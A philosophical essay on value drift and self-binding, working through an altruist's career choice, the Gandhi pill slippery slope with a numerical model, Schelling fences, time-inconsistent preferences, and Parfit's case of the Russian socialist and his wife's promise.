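Ana has a simpler reply. She can't imagine how the later life would feel, and this affects the 250. But the 174 counts good done for poor people, which she can estimate from what former employees went on to give, without knowing what it is like to be one of them. Some critics similarly argue that parts of parenthood are objectively meaningful and that people can understand them beforehand. Paul has answered, in a passage that Pereira quotes, that valuing love or friendship without the lived experience leads to "a weird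 sort of zombification" of what people value. That is a fair point about love, but it has much less force against Ana, who wants fewer people to be poor, and not for the sake of any experience of her own. So Paul's argument is mostly a problem for those who want to count the later self, and only a small one for Ana's original calculation.

### Whether any values deserve protection

Some people who discuss value drift online think the worry is a mistake. They would say that Ana cares about poverty because of her upbringing, her friends and what she happened to read. If new conditions change her values, the same process is just continuing, and she resists it because she is attached to her current values and afraid of change. They also point out that most altruists would dislike a scheme that used incentives to keep racists racist, and should feel uneasy about using one to keep themselves altruistic.

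Every value has causes of this kind, so the argument also has to assume that a value isn't worth preserving if its holder could easily have ended up with a different one. Ana can reject that value judgement. She can admit that she grew up caring about the poor by luck, and still care about them.

People choose their surroundings as well as adapt to them. Ana's decision about where to work is as much a part of how her values develop as anything her colleagues do to her. If a defender says he is only describing how minds adapt to their surroundings, his description gives her no reason to stop trying to influence how her values change.

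The comparison with racists is better. Like the case of the loan shark, it shows that protecting one's values isn't always admirable. But the scheme is wrong partly because racism is wrong, so the comparison doesn't show that all values have an equally weak claim to protection.

A more modest version of the view is that losing one person's values matters less than losing those of an agent that ran the world, because one person's values rarely control much. Most giving would indeed carry on without Ana, but the 210 of good that goes undone if she stops after year three already counts only her own share.

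### Being glad afterwards

People who side with the later self often rely on the prediction "I'll be glad I did it." Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, begins with a case where this reasoning works. She is deciding whether to write her paper or go to a film, sees that tomorrow she'd be glad to have worked, and concludes that she should work.

Harman then considers a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby. If the girl has one, she will love the child and be glad that she conceived when she did. Harman thinks this gladness would be perfectly reasonable, even if the mother could see that her life would have gone much better had she waited, but that the girl should still wait.

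A principle Harman calls Reflection for Desires seems to support the girl's inference. Under this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer it, and that she won't then be in a worse position to know the facts or judge values. Harman argues that the girl's case refutes the principle. The mother's preference is reasonable because she loves a particular child, and the girl doesn't yet have a child to love. So the same preference can be reasonable after a choice and unreasonable before it, even though nobody has learned anything or become worse at judging.

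A simpler objection to the inference is that it seems to support both choices, since the girl will also be glad if she waits and has a son in her twenties. Harman accepts this but thinks it doesn't go deep enough. Someone could conclude that both choices are reasonable because she would regret neither, but having a baby at fourteen still isn't reasonable. Asking which choice would make her more glad doesn't help either. Harman describes a mother of four who is barely managing and knows that a fifth child would make the whole family considerably worse off. She would be far more glad of the child than of her prudence, but she should still be prudent.

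Foreseen regret can mislead in the opposite direction. Cheragh, in Pettigrew's book, has been planning a novel for five years. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise and she will wish she hadn't. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had. She will regret either choice, so trying to avoid regret can't help her decide.

In the case closest to value erosion, a woman considers joining the army reserves in peacetime. She likes her tendency to challenge authority and doesn't mind being lazy. She expects the army to make her tough and respectful of authority, and to make her value being that way. Harman rejects the reasoning "I'll be glad I joined" here too, though many people would find it persuasive. Harman treats future gladness as evidence that certain facts can defeat. The gladness might be unreasonable or rest on misleading evidence. It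 might also come from love and attachment, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been.

One might object that Harman's counterexamples depend on love for particular people, and that the principle could still hold elsewhere. She replies that once the general principle has failed, we have no reason to believe a restricted version. Her reply is a little hasty, because a principle that is false in general can still be true in some cases, such as that of army recruits.

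Harman's account of the good cases does more to answer the objection. The paper-writer should work because working is the better choice, and she will later be glad for the same reason, so her gladness is a sign of what she should do. Harman says much the same about someone who turns down a lucrative job with eighty-hour weeks for one that leaves more time for family. Ana, however, would be glad at the firm because it had changed her standards, whether or not she had chosen well. Like the fading anger in the Bay Area case, her gladness would hardly change the odds that she had made the right choice.

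Harman asks what a person can learn from future gladness about which choice is better. She notes that the gladness would matter differently on a theory that equates well-being with satisfied desires, because the satisfaction would be part of what makes the choice good. Pettigrew's argument is closer to that theory. He counts the later self's values because the decision affects her, so showing that her approval is poor evidence about the better choice doesn't answer his argument.

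### What erosion does to the later self's claim

The later Ana might therefore deserve attention as an adviser, because she knows something that Ana doesn't, or as someone who has to live with the decision. Her advice deserves much more weight if her values came from persuasion rather than erosion. Suppose Ana expected to meet lawyers at the firm who had good evidence that most aid does harm. She should want to hear it, and if she learned today that studying it carefully would convince her, she would already have reason to doubt her plans. But if she expects to stop caring only because her colleagues don't care, she can discount her later opinion almost entirely.

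The erosion of Ana's values seems to matter much less to her later self's standing as someone who lives with the result. A man who took his love of quiet from a silent household, and never examined it, still suffers if he has to live above a nightclub. The pleasure that the later Ana takes in her flat is likewise real, however she came to want it. Even autonomous people get much of what they value from others, so it is hard to argue that her values count for less because they came from outside and are not fully her own. The same difficulty made Nguyen give up his own appeal to autonomy. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, remarks that philosophers have hardly considered how preference change, whether it starts outside a person or within, bears on autonomy.

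But if Ana turns down the firm, the later Ana with eroded values never exists, so nobody is left disappointed. The later Ana who works at the charity instead will probably be content. Ana may have some reason to bring about a satisfied later self, but she can do that in either job. A later self whom the firm's lawyers would have persuaded wouldn't exist to be disappointed either, though Ana would lose what that self could have taught her.

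Sometimes a person's values will change whatever they do. Fernando, in Pettigrew's book, can irrevocably sign away a tenth of his pension to effective charities. He wants to, but expects that by the time he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. He can't avoid this change, so his later self's wishes have a stronger claim on him than the eroded Ana's have on her while she is still deciding where to work. At that stage Ana could reasonably set w at 0.1 or lower, which makes the firm worth at most about 184 and leaves the charity ahead. If debts forced her to take the job anyway, she would be in something like Fernando's position and would owe the later Ana more consideration.

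## Why small steps are harder to refuse than one large one

So far Ana has had one decision to make, and any change in her values came all at once after year three. Values more often erode over many decisions. An employee agrees to a late evening, then to a more expensive flat, then to a client she would rather not have helped, and each agreement slightly changes the values she brings to the next decision. Someone may accept every step of a change that they would have refused as a single offer.

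Scott Alexander's LessWrong post *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* explains this with a story about Gandhi. Gandhi would refuse $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer, because he doesn't want people to die. But he accepts $1 million to take a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to murder, because he would still be very unlikely to kill anyone and could give the money to charity, perhaps saving some lives. He then gets the same offer again.

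Alexander supposes that the original Gandhi would be willing to go down to 95%, which may be the lowest level at which he can be sure of living by his ideals. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill has already taken five, so he cares a little less about pacifism. He still doesn't want to become a murderer, but 90% wouldn't seem a disaster to him. If each successive Gandhi is comfortable with becoming 5% more murderous than he already is, he will keep taking pills until he is killing people in the streets of Delhi.

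### A model of the pills

A small model makes the story more precise. Count money in millions of dollars, and let each pill remove 1% of the original reluctance, so that a hundred pills remove all of it. Suppose that a Gandhi who is thinking of taking x more pills values the result, by the values he has at that moment, at

V(x) = x − 0.1x²

The money grows in proportion to the number of pills, but the moral loss grows with the square of that number, so moving twice as far from his present values is four times as bad. One pill is worth 0.9 to him. Five are worth 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, the maximum, since a sixth would lower the total to 2.4. Ten are worth nothing, and all hundred are worth 100 − 1,000 = −900, so he would refuse to take the hundred as a single dose, even for $100 million.

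After five pills, Gandhi applies the same formula with his changed values. The original Gandhi thought the sixth pill would make things worse by 0.1, but the Gandhi who has taken five values it at 0.9 and would like five more. He reasons the same way at every later stage, so a naive Gandhi who plans to stop at five ends up taking a hundred. Each pill looks like a gain of 0.9 when he takes it, but the original Gandhi would count all hundred as a loss of 900.

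The slide depends on each pill causing a larger loss than the last. If Gandhi lost a steady 0.5 per pill, he would want all hundred from the beginning, and if he lost a steady 1.5, he would never start. The slide also depends on his standard shifting as he takes the pills. If, after five pills, he still measured his losses from his original position, he would stop there. Alexander says real slippery slopes resemble the story when changing the rules also changes people's opinion of how the rules should change.

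Gandhi's pills work at once, and he could keep taking them even if he measured their effects perfectly. The self-modifying machines of Tětek and colleagues could come to harm in a different way, by accepting bad changes because the damage lay far in the future.

### Where foresight stops the slide

Why can't Gandhi take five pills and refuse the sixth? The economists Rizzo and Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, call this the automaton objection, because slippery-slope arguments seem to treat later decision-makers as automata who can't help choosing badly. They reply that earlier decisions can make later ones harder to resist, and that different people often make the later ones. Gandhi's case is in between, since he is still free to refuse the sixth pill but by then doesn't want to.

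A sophisticated Gandhi would predict this and plan around it. Suppose he knows that there are exactly a hundred pills and that the offers end as soon as he refuses one, and suppose he refuses whenever he is indifferent. He can then work backwards from the last pill.

With one pill left, he would take it, because it is worth 0.9. With two left, he knows that taking one means taking both, which together are worth 1.6, so he accepts. The same reasoning holds for any number up to nine. With ten left, accepting one would lead him to take all ten, which together are worth 0, so he refuses. With eleven left, he can safely accept one, since he knows he will refuse the next.

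| Pills left | Pills he would end up taking if he accepted | Their worth to him at that point | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | Accept |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | Accept |
| 9 | 9 | 0.9 | Accept |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | Refuse |
| 11 | 1 | 0.9 | Accept |
| 19 | 9 | 0.9 | Accept |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | Refuse |

The pattern repeats every ten pills, so he stops whenever the number left is a multiple of ten. A hundred is a multiple of ten, so he refuses the first pill and gets nothing, although he would have liked to take five. Starting with 99 pills, he would have taken nine, and starting with 95, he would have taken exactly the five he wanted.

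Where Gandhi stops depends even on how he breaks ties. If he accepts when he is indifferent, he stops at multiples of eleven instead, so he takes one pill if he is offered a hundred and none if he is offered 99.

Foresight does keep Gandhi from sliding all the way down the slope, and in this model he never takes more than ten pills. But where he stops depends on how many offers happen to remain, not on how much he values peace or money. Most people can't do this calculation. An employee doesn't know how many more compromises she will face in her career, so she can't reason backward from the last one.

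### Schelling fences

Alexander's remedy is to choose a stopping place in advance and commit to it. The economist Thomas Schelling had observed that people who can't communicate may still coordinate by settling on an option that stands out, now known as a Schelling point. A Schelling fence is a dividing line that stands out in this way and that a person or group resolves to defend. Gandhi could swear an oath to take only five pills. If he didn't trust himself to keep it, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he took a sixth. In the model, a Gandhi at 95% can gain at most $2.5 million by taking more pills, so possessions worth more than that to him would be enough to stop him.

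The oath alone is less secure. Alexander notes that Gandhi at 95% would be eager to use the same strategy to hold himself to 90%, which is just as round a number.

His other example shows how a line can hold without hostages. He is playing the computer strategy game *Civilization* and wants to be in bed by midnight. At midnight he cares a lot about the next ten minutes and very little about whether he goes to bed at 12:10 or 12:20, so he gives himself another ten minutes. At 12:10 he reasons the same way, and he is still playing when the sun comes up. But if he settles on midnight early in the evening, he can later see his choice as between stopping now and abandoning "the only credible Schelling point", after which he would probably play all night, and that prospect frightens him enough to turn the computer off.

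One commenter on Alexander's post used a conflict between two opponents to explain why a conspicuous line is credible. Anyone can claim that they will never give up a position while secretly planning to retreat. The claim is easier to believe at a conspicuous line, because a defender who abandons it loses everything up to the next strong line, which may not exist. They will also find it harder to convince anyone that they will defend another line. A person resisting erosion of their values has to convince their own later self, as a defender has to convince an opponent.

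In the model, the commenter's point becomes a condition on the distance between fences. Suppose the offers never run out, and a Gandhi who crosses one fence will keep taking pills until he reaches the next, d pills further along. Crossing is then worth d − 0.1d² to him, which is positive whenever d is less than ten, so a fence holds only if the next one is at least ten pills away. If he put up a fence every five pills, he would cross each one, because each crossing would be worth 2.5. Someone who sets fallback limits in case her first one fails may therefore make the first one easier to cross.

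A line also seems more likely to hold if people see a reason for it. Rizzo and Whitman discuss a proposal to use an IQ score to decide which murderers are too intellectually disabled to be executed. A fixed cut-off stops courts from moving by small analogies from one case to the next. But people can still ask why, if the state may execute everyone above the cut-off, it may not execute someone one point below. Rizzo and Whitman think that the arbitrariness of such a rule may weaken people's resolve to keep it. An example of a less arbitrary line, which some people propose in the abortion debate, is the point at which a fetus develops a functioning cerebral cortex.

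A person who draws a line to guard against erosion also needs a reason for it that she will still find convincing after her values have started to change. Suppose Ana cares about the poor and so resolves never to act for landlords who evict poor tenants. If her concern for the poor fades, she loses her reason for keeping the resolution. A resolution never to mislead a court may last longer, because she could lose interest in poverty and still care about honesty, or fear being struck off.

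People can also evade a self-imposed rule by changing it. A commenter on *Schelling Fences versus Marginal Thinking*, another LessWrong post, follows the principle of never breaking a rule, only changing it after careful thought and then following the new one. This prevents impulsive exceptions, but it offers less protection to someone whose opinion of the rule is gradually changing because, as Rizzo and Whitman observe, a temptation to make an exception can reappear as a temptation to change the rule.

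### Treating the first step as the whole slope

Another commenter on Alexander's post suggested that Gandhi should instead treat the decision to take one step as a decision to go all the way, since he can foresee that at 95% he would make a similar trade to reach 90%, and so on to the bottom. The commenter found the same idea in popular wisdom, such as when fictional characters say "there is no just once" about a policeman bending the rules or an alcoholic having one drink. In the model, a Gandhi who thinks this way compares −900 with 0 and refuses the first pill.

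The commenter called the link between the steps "acausal", alluding to timeless decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if deciding what everyone who reasons the same way will do. Someone objected that the link is an ordinary causal one, since becoming a 95% Gandhi leads to becoming a 90% Gandhi.

If the link is causal, the whole-slope view is a prediction that may be false. The sophisticated Gandhi with 99 pills takes nine and stops, so his first pill doesn't commit him to the rest. If the link lies in the reasoning, the view depends on every Gandhi facing a problem of the same form. Whatever argument persuades one of them that another pill will do no harm should persuade the next one too. That gives Gandhi good reason to distrust the argument, but it doesn't yet show that he should refuse every pill, because "take five and stop" is also a policy, and the original Gandhi prefers it.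 The policy fails only because the Gandhi at 95% starts counting again from zero, which a resolute Gandhi wouldn't do.

Rizzo and Whitman describe a similar response, in which the decision-maker accepts that the good and bad steps can't be separated and weighs them as a package. They call this the simplest response but not a satisfying one, and say that people usually look for a rule that would allow the good steps without the bad. Treating the slope as a whole makes most sense where no such rule would hold. The alcoholic who refuses the first drink has, in effect, set his limit at zero. He has probably tried several higher limits, and none stands out as clearly as zero.

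### How laws change attitudes

In public life, the people who take the later steps are usually not the ones who took the first. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), counts as a slippery slope any case in which a decision A, which someone might like, makes it materially more likely that others will bring about B, which that person opposes. He mentions that people may also fear coming to support B themselves, but leaves that case aside. His account of how laws change attitudes still helps to explain that case, because laws could change a person's values as the pills change Gandhi's.

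Volokh calls one kind of slope *attitude-altering*. People lack the time to study most questions, so they treat a law as some evidence that its assumptions are sound. Someone who knows nothing about peyote may infer from the ban that it is dangerous, reasoning that Congress probably consulted experts. Volokh thinks this can be quite reasonable. He cites a survey in which support for racial preferences in federal contracting rose from 43% to 57% when respondents learned that Congress had already enacted them.

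The inference can also lead a society to go further than the original law. In 1979 the US Supreme Court ruled that the government did not need a warrant to record the telephone numbers a person dialled. When Congress considered similar tracking of internet use in 2001, most people on both sides took that ruling for granted and argued over whether web pages were like telephone numbers.

A new employee is in much the same position as Volokh's busy voter. If respectable colleagues round up the hours they bill, she may reasonably suspect that they know something about billing that she doesn't. Volokh expects attitudes to shift more easily when people have no strong opinion, trust the institution and find the question complicated. All three conditions often hold for a first-year employee.

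Earlier steps can also make a later one look moderate. In an experiment that Volokh describes, half the people choosing between a cheap camera and a mid-range one picked the mid-range. When the experimenters added an expensive model, people chose the mid-range camera over the cheap one by more than two and a half to one. Similarly, a ban on all handguns may look extreme when there are no restrictions, but like a compromise once small handguns are illegal and people are discussing restrictions on rifles. Once Gandhi is at 95%, dropping to 90% likewise looks as mild as dropping from 100% to 95% did before.

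Volokh's account also suggests why some limits don't last. Suppose a court rules that the state may punish racial, sexual and religious slurs but no other insults. Later judges may accept the principle that insults can be punished but drop the limit, because they see no good reason to stop at those three. Similarly, an employee whose rule allows her to shade the truth only in negotiations could start to think it acceptable elsewhere.

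He treats *small change tolerance* as a separate mechanism, in which nobody's attitude has to change because each step is too small for busy people to bother about. He compares it to the story of the frog in slowly heated water, though he adds that real frogs may not behave this way. If the laboratory findings about overlooking gradual misconduct are sound, they are examples of this mechanism. Someone who fails to notice small changes would benefit from recording how much she gives or how often she works late, but a record wouldn't help Gandhi, who knows exactly how many pills he has taken and approves.

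Volokh doesn't assume that a change of attitude is bad. People who oppose a broad market in human organs might see a limited one work well and change their minds, and he says that what some call learning is "precisely what others might call bad 'desensitization.'" He suggests that people who oppose the larger step might still support the smaller one if they have reason to doubt their judgement that the larger step is bad and are fairly confident that any experience that persuades others will persuade them too.

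The second condition gives a voter some protection, because she can compare her own reaction with other people's. If her neighbours come to accept the limited market and she does not, she has some evidence that they merely got used to it. A person considering a change in her own values cannot make this comparison, because she already predicts that her later self will be persuaded. She has to rely on the first condition and on whether the experience would change her mind only if the new values deserved it.

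### What fences and refusals cost

A commenter on *Schelling Fences versus Marginal Thinking* objected that a fence holds people to the position their present values endorse but doesn't preserve those values, and that it "hurts people with future changed values." Suppose Ana resolves to give away a tenth of her income for life and then loses interest in the poor. The resolution will still cost her a tenth of her income each year, even though it didn't keep her values from changing.

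The post's author replied that people cultivate virtues by repeated action, so keeping to the fence strengthens the values behind it. The critic agreed that this happens to some extent, but thought the conflict between the rule and the person's wishes would usually be the larger effect. The critic argued in part that a fence that really preserved the values would soon be unnecessary, but conceded that the objection would not apply where preventing drift mattered much more than sparing people that conflict.

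The objection is stronger against some fences than others. Gandhi's oath limits the number of pills he takes, and the pills cause the change, so his values can't fall below 95% as long as he keeps the oath. Ana's resolution limits what she does with her money but leaves her among the same colleagues. A resolution to leave the firm after two years would be more like Gandhi's. Even that kind of fence has a drawback, since Gandhi at 95% forgoes five more pills that he would value at 2.5. But the oath also preserves nearly all of his original reluctance to murder.

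The other objection is that people who refuse every first step give up benefits. Alexander finds it odd to say that Gandhi should turn down what is practically a free million dollars when a 99% Gandhi might act just like the original. Volokh describes the same problem in politics. Many voters might think a gun register sensible in itself but vote against it because they fear it would lead to confiscation. He adds that a constitutional right to own guns could reduce that fear and make them more willing to accept the register. A fence can therefore make people more open to change, as it does for a Gandhi who takes five pills because he trusts himself to stop. Volokh warns, though, that such a right might also change attitudes and so eventually lead to the register's repeal.

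How much trust Gandhi needs depends on what lies at the bottom. Let p be the chance that the fence fails and he takes all the pills. By the original Gandhi's values, starting is worth

2.5 × (1 − p) − 900p

which is positive only if p is below about 0.28%, or one chance in 360. If there were only twenty pills, the bottom would be worth 20 − 40 = −20, and he could accept a risk of up to 11%. So it makes sense to refuse the first step when the slope ends in something terrible, even if the fence is very good. It makes much less sense when the worst outcome is a modest loss.

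Many ordinary slopes are of the milder kind. For those, *Schelling Fences versus Marginal Thinking* recommends fences to protect values that are hard to measure or slow to show results, and commitments to other people. Its author stops work when it is time to pick up the children, because missing one evening always seems to matter little and the habit of family dinners is easy to undervalue. The paper advises against fences where circumstances change quickly, or where the line is a measurable result rather than something a person directly controls, since the measure can replace the goal, as in Nguyen's cases of value capture.

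## Binding oneself against a lasting change of values

The friend who holds Gandhi's valuables will follow the same instructions however Gandhi's values change. Economists have been able to explain since the 1950s why a rational person might even pay to give someone that much power over their later choices, though doing so may look like an admission of irrationality.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a consumer who has a fixed stock to use up over some period and faces no uncertainty. At any moment, he judges a plan by adding up the utility he will get at each date, weighted by how far off that date is. Strotz distinguished this weighting from caring about a date for its own sake. Someone may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, and that reason is as good in March as in August. If he also cares more about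 pleasures the nearer they are, the champagne will matter more to him as the day approaches, and his plans may change.

Suppose that a saver gives a weight of 1 to what she spends now, 0.6 to what she spends in a year and 0.5 to what she spends in two years. She owns a bond that will bring her 100 units of utility if she cashes it next year and 130 if she waits a year longer. Seen from today:

cash next year = 0.6 × 100 = 60

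cash the year after = 0.5 × 130 = 65

She plans to wait. A year later, cashing the bond at once is worth 100, while waiting is worth 0.6 × 130 = 78, so she cashes it. Nothing unexpected has happened, and she calculated correctly both times. But by the standard she uses today, she would be better off if the bank refused to pay her early.

Strotz proved that in his model such conflicts disappear only if each extra year reduces the weight by the same proportion, as with 1, 0.6 and 0.36. He called this the harmony case. Anyone whose weights follow a different pattern will keep abandoning earlier plans, and Strotz saw "nothing patently irrational" in that, as long as the person takes it into account. They can do so by precommitting, which means making the choice irrevocable or arranging a penalty for their future self if they abandon it, or by choosing the best plan that they will actually follow.

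Ana does the latter when she chooses the charity. She would most like to join the firm and give for ten years, which would be worth 300, but she probably wouldn't follow that plan. Joining the firm without a safeguard is worth 174, and choosing the charity is worth 200. If she could bind herself at the firm, she might recover some of the difference between 200 and 300.

Strotz's model doesn't include a change of values like the one Ana might undergo, though. What his consumer enjoys at a given date never changes, only how much weight he gives it depending on how far away that date is. The saver who cashes the bond next year will still want her later selves to be patient, but if Ana loses her concern for the poor, she won't want anyone to make her keep giving.

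### A man who comes back and a man who does not

*Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (Schelling, 1982), given as Tanner Lectures at the University of Michigan, begins with a scene from an old film of *Moby Dick*. The whale has severed Captain Ahab's leg, and three seamen hold him down while the ship's blacksmith approaches with a red-hot iron to seal the wound. Ahab understands what the iron is for and begs them not to use it. They ignore him, and he later shows no regret and bears them no grudge.

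Ahab's shipmates and Ulysses' crew side with an earlier self who will soon return and will probably thank them. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit imagined a case in which the earlier self doesn't return. A nineteenth-century Russian socialist will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. His ideals are essential to him, he says, and if he loses them she should think that he has ceased to exist and regard her husband "only as his later self". His ideals do fade. He asks her to revoke the document and tells her he releases her from her promise.

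Ulysses agrees with the plan before the Sirens sing and again afterwards, so his wishes at those times outweigh what he wants while tied to the mast. The young Russian does not expect to agree with his plan later. His older self will lose a fortune because of it and may resent the loss until he dies.

How much difference this makes depends on how much a person's later gratitude proves, and Schelling came to doubt that it proves much. When Ahab thanks the crew, he is no longer facing the iron. If they then told him that his other leg needed the same treatment, he might want to take his thanks back. Schelling decided that he could not weigh an hour of agony against a life, even for himself, and that when he backs the Ahab who wants to live he is simply taking sides. But if Ahab's gratitude doesn't show that the crew did right, then the older Russian's resentment doesn't show that his wife did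 wrong. The young man does then need some other reason for thinking that he may decide.

### Whether the older man can release his wife

Normally, the person who received a promise can waive it. Parfit allows an exception when something clouds that person's judgement. If a smoker makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes, his begging for one later doesn't release the friend. Declaring in advance that one's later word won't count is not enough by itself to prevent a release. Parfit later compared such a declaration to a general ordering his troops to attack at dawn and disregard any order to the contrary. If he then tells them to retreat, they should retreat.

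Parfit supposes that the wife doesn't think her husband's judgement is clouded. She can still refuse him if she believes that she made her promise to somebody else. On what Parfit calls the Complex View, a person's survival consists in continuities of body and mind, including memories, intentions and lasting traits of character, which can be stronger or weaker. He compares it to the survival of a nation. Historians divide Russia's past into the Empire and the Soviet Union, and the wife may find it just as accurate to divide her husband's life into two successive selves. Her promise would then resemble a promise to look after the children of a man who has since died, and nobody alive could release her from it. Parfit says that the Complex View makes this way of thinking more plausible, but he doesn't claim that it follows.

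Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, accepts Parfit's account of promising for the sake of argument and finds that the young man's plan fails under it. Parfit relies on the principle that only the self who received a promise can waive it, but his account also includes the principle that a self can bind only itself. If the middle-aged landowner is a different self, the young man has signed away land that will belong to somebody else, which he had no right to do.

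Beck next objects that the Russian's wife changes too. About twenty years separate the promise from the request, and Parfit himself says that psychological connections weaken over such a period. If she has also become a new self, she is no longer bound by what her younger self promised. She may not even be his wife any longer, because marriage vows usually end when a spouse dies and Parfit compares the young man's change to a death. In that case, there is no wife to give the consent that the document requires.

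This last point is something of a joke, but Beck also makes a more ordinary one. When the husband loses his socialism, he keeps some of his memories, projects and traits. His wife made her promise to a whole man, "not only to the socialist aspect of him", so the man who remains still has some right to release her. Beck says no one knows whether that right cancels what is left of her obligation.

Parfit could partly answer this with his remark that, if children can inherit their parents' commitments, later selves can inherit those of earlier ones. The older landowner would then inherit his younger self's commitment to give away the land, and his wife would inherit her younger self's promise. But heirs tend to inherit claims as well as debts. A son who takes over his father's debts can usually also forgive what others owed his father. By the same reasoning, the older landowner might inherit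 the power to release his wife from her promise.

Beck's point about the remaining connections seems most damaging when values erode in the ordinary way. After three years at the firm, Ana would still have the same parents, most of the same friends and the same sense of humour. It would be hard to tell her that the person who made her plans had died. So Parfit's argument gives the wife a reason to refuse only if losing one ideal can amount to losing a self, and for most people it probably can't.

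(The philosopher Christine Korsgaard objects to the plan from another direction, complaining that the young man treats his own later decision as a danger to contain.)

The wife's trouble comes largely from having made her promise to her husband. Promising the peasants instead might protect them more easily, because they would then be the ones who could release her, and nobody would need a theory of successive selves. Ana could similarly promise a clinic that she will pay a nurse's salary for five years. The clinic would hire the nurse because of the promise, and Ana could not cancel the promise later just because she had lost interest in the poor. She might break it anyway, but she would be wronging people who relied on her, and she could see that without caring about poverty in general.

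### Which self the law should side with

Courts would face the wife's problem if people could ask them for help against their own later wishes. Schelling found that American law gave almost no help to people who act "as if two selves were alternately in command", such as the smoker who resolves every morning to quit. A weight-loss camp could not hold a client who asked to leave, even if he had enrolled on the understanding that it would. Nobody could write a will that he could not change, so the unchangeable will that Pettigrew imagined would have been impossible. A promise to make a gift did not bind the giver. A man who wanted discipline could join the army, but only because the army had its own interest in keeping him. The law enforces promises made to someone else, but not vows a person makes to himself.

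Schelling finds this odd, since the law otherwise treats the power to bind oneself as part of freedom, and he imagines how it might enforce vows. A drinker could register as someone bartenders may not serve. A smoker could give the police a permanent warrant to search his home for cigarettes. People could sign contracts that do not let them release the other party. One such idea had already received serious attention. A patient would authorise a psychiatrist in advance to commit him to hospital during a future episode, even if he refused treatment at the time.

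Schelling also describes what could go wrong. The wrong self might "get the jump" and use the law to entrench itself. A man who had sworn off cigarettes might learn that he was dying and would lose nothing by smoking. Emergencies would arise that no one had foreseen when making the contract. He worries most about coercion, because employers, judges and spouses could demand vows once the law made them available. He cites a Los Angeles judge who offered probation to a mother convicted of welfare fraud if she agreed to sterilisation. He recommends cautious experiment, and thinks long-term renunciations of freedom are least dangerous when the government doesn't have to enforce them.

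Changes of mind are a bigger problem for promises that guard values than for promises about smoking. The smoker's contract could include an exception for terminal illness, which a doctor can certify. The young Russian would need an exception for the case in which he has learned something that makes giving the land away a mistake, and no official can easily tell that from loss of interest. (How firmly to bind oneself when the change might be an improvement is a difficult question in its own right.)

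The usual reasons for siding with the earlier self also don't apply here. In Schelling's easy cases, the self that bystanders overrule is drowsy, drunk, terrified, infatuated or craving something. Elster proposed treating the self that plans ahead as the authentic one, because the other is usually absorbed in the present episode. But the older Russian is sober and can plan decades ahead. Schelling thinks it may be a mistake to look for the authentic self even when two selves alternate, because a patient who begs for death every night and for life every day may be equally sincere both times. In that case, he says, whoever has to choose is dividing benefits between two claimants. He also notes that selves who never exist at the same time can hardly negotiate, although he imagines each of them hiring a lawyer to do it.

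Elster changed his mind about constitutions because of a similar problem. *Ulysses Rebound* (Rothwell, 2025) recounts that in 1979 Elster suggested that voters use features of a constitution, such as periodic elections, to protect themselves from their own impulses. Friedrich Hayek had also compared a constitution to Peter sober binding Peter drunk. By 2000 Elster thought his earlier view was mistaken, because constitutions may bind other people instead of those who write them, and may be unable to bind anyone. Rothwell replies that commitments needn't be self-imposed to be real, and that Elster was misled by a theory of individual self-binding.

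Elster's two doubts apply equally to the Russian and to a constitution. If the older man is different enough to count as someone else, the young man is binding another person. If he is the same man, it is unclear why he may not undo what he did. The young man could avoid this problem legally by completing a transfer instead of promising one. If he had already owned the land and handed it over, his older self would have had no more legal claim to it than to money he spent in his youth.

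### Resolute choice and an earlier self's policy

Someone who could count on being resolute would not need a court or a reliable wife to hold them to their plans. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). One of his examples is a person who resolves in the morning to diet and then faces dinner. A sophisticated dieter may stay at home to avoid dessert, while a resolute one goes out, enjoys the company and sticks to the diet. Because the resolute dieter gets both benefits without having to arrange any constraints, McClennen argued that resolution can be the rational policy.

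The dieter still wants to be slimmer at the dinner table, though, and so still has a reason to follow the plan. If Ana joins the firm, resolves to give 30 a year and then loses interest in the poor, she no longer has her reason for giving.

She might keep the resolution for another reason, such as pride in doing what she said she would. Or she may think it fair, since her younger self accepted the job only on the understanding that the giving would continue, and she now enjoys the job. But neither reason has to convince her, because she has the job whether or not she keeps giving, much as a traveller can walk off without paying the agreed fare once a stranger has driven him home. Resolution can therefore outlast a particular value only if the person has another value, such as fidelity or fairness, that working at the firm doesn't change. Research on restraint suggests that people should also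 be slow to assume they have enough of it.

Writers on LessWrong have discussed a more elaborate version of the idea, based on updateless decision theory. An agent using this theory follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned its situation, rather than doing what seems best given everything it now knows. Normally the agent goes back only to its earlier state of knowledge and keeps its present preferences. One writer found this combination suspicious and suggested going back to the earlier preferences as well, including preferences about how one's values should develop.

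This is attractive for Ana because her policy could apply the licence criterion. She could follow her new values if evidence about aid had changed her mind, and go on giving if she had merely stopped caring. This would let her treat the two changes differently, which she couldn't do with a rope or a simple instruction to keep giving.

But it leaves open how far back to go. If lukeprog had returned to the values he held as a believer, he might have had to stay in church. The same LessWrong writer compared a commitment to a part of oneself that still votes but no longer learns, and admitted that people may make such commitments before they know enough to make good ones.

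The method also shares resolution's weakness, since it works only if the later Ana wants to consult her younger self. An agent that still has its old aims can follow a policy it chose in ignorance on the grounds that such policies serve those aims on average. Ana in year four has no such reason, because the policy serves aims she has dropped. She will ask what her younger self would have wanted only if she thinks she owes that self a hearing.

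### What a device can rest on

If a person can still abandon her plan after her values change, she will keep to it only when she would lose more from the penalty than she would gain from abandoning the plan, judged by her new values. So a binding device can work either by making it impossible for her to abandon the plan or by threatening something she will still care about after the change.

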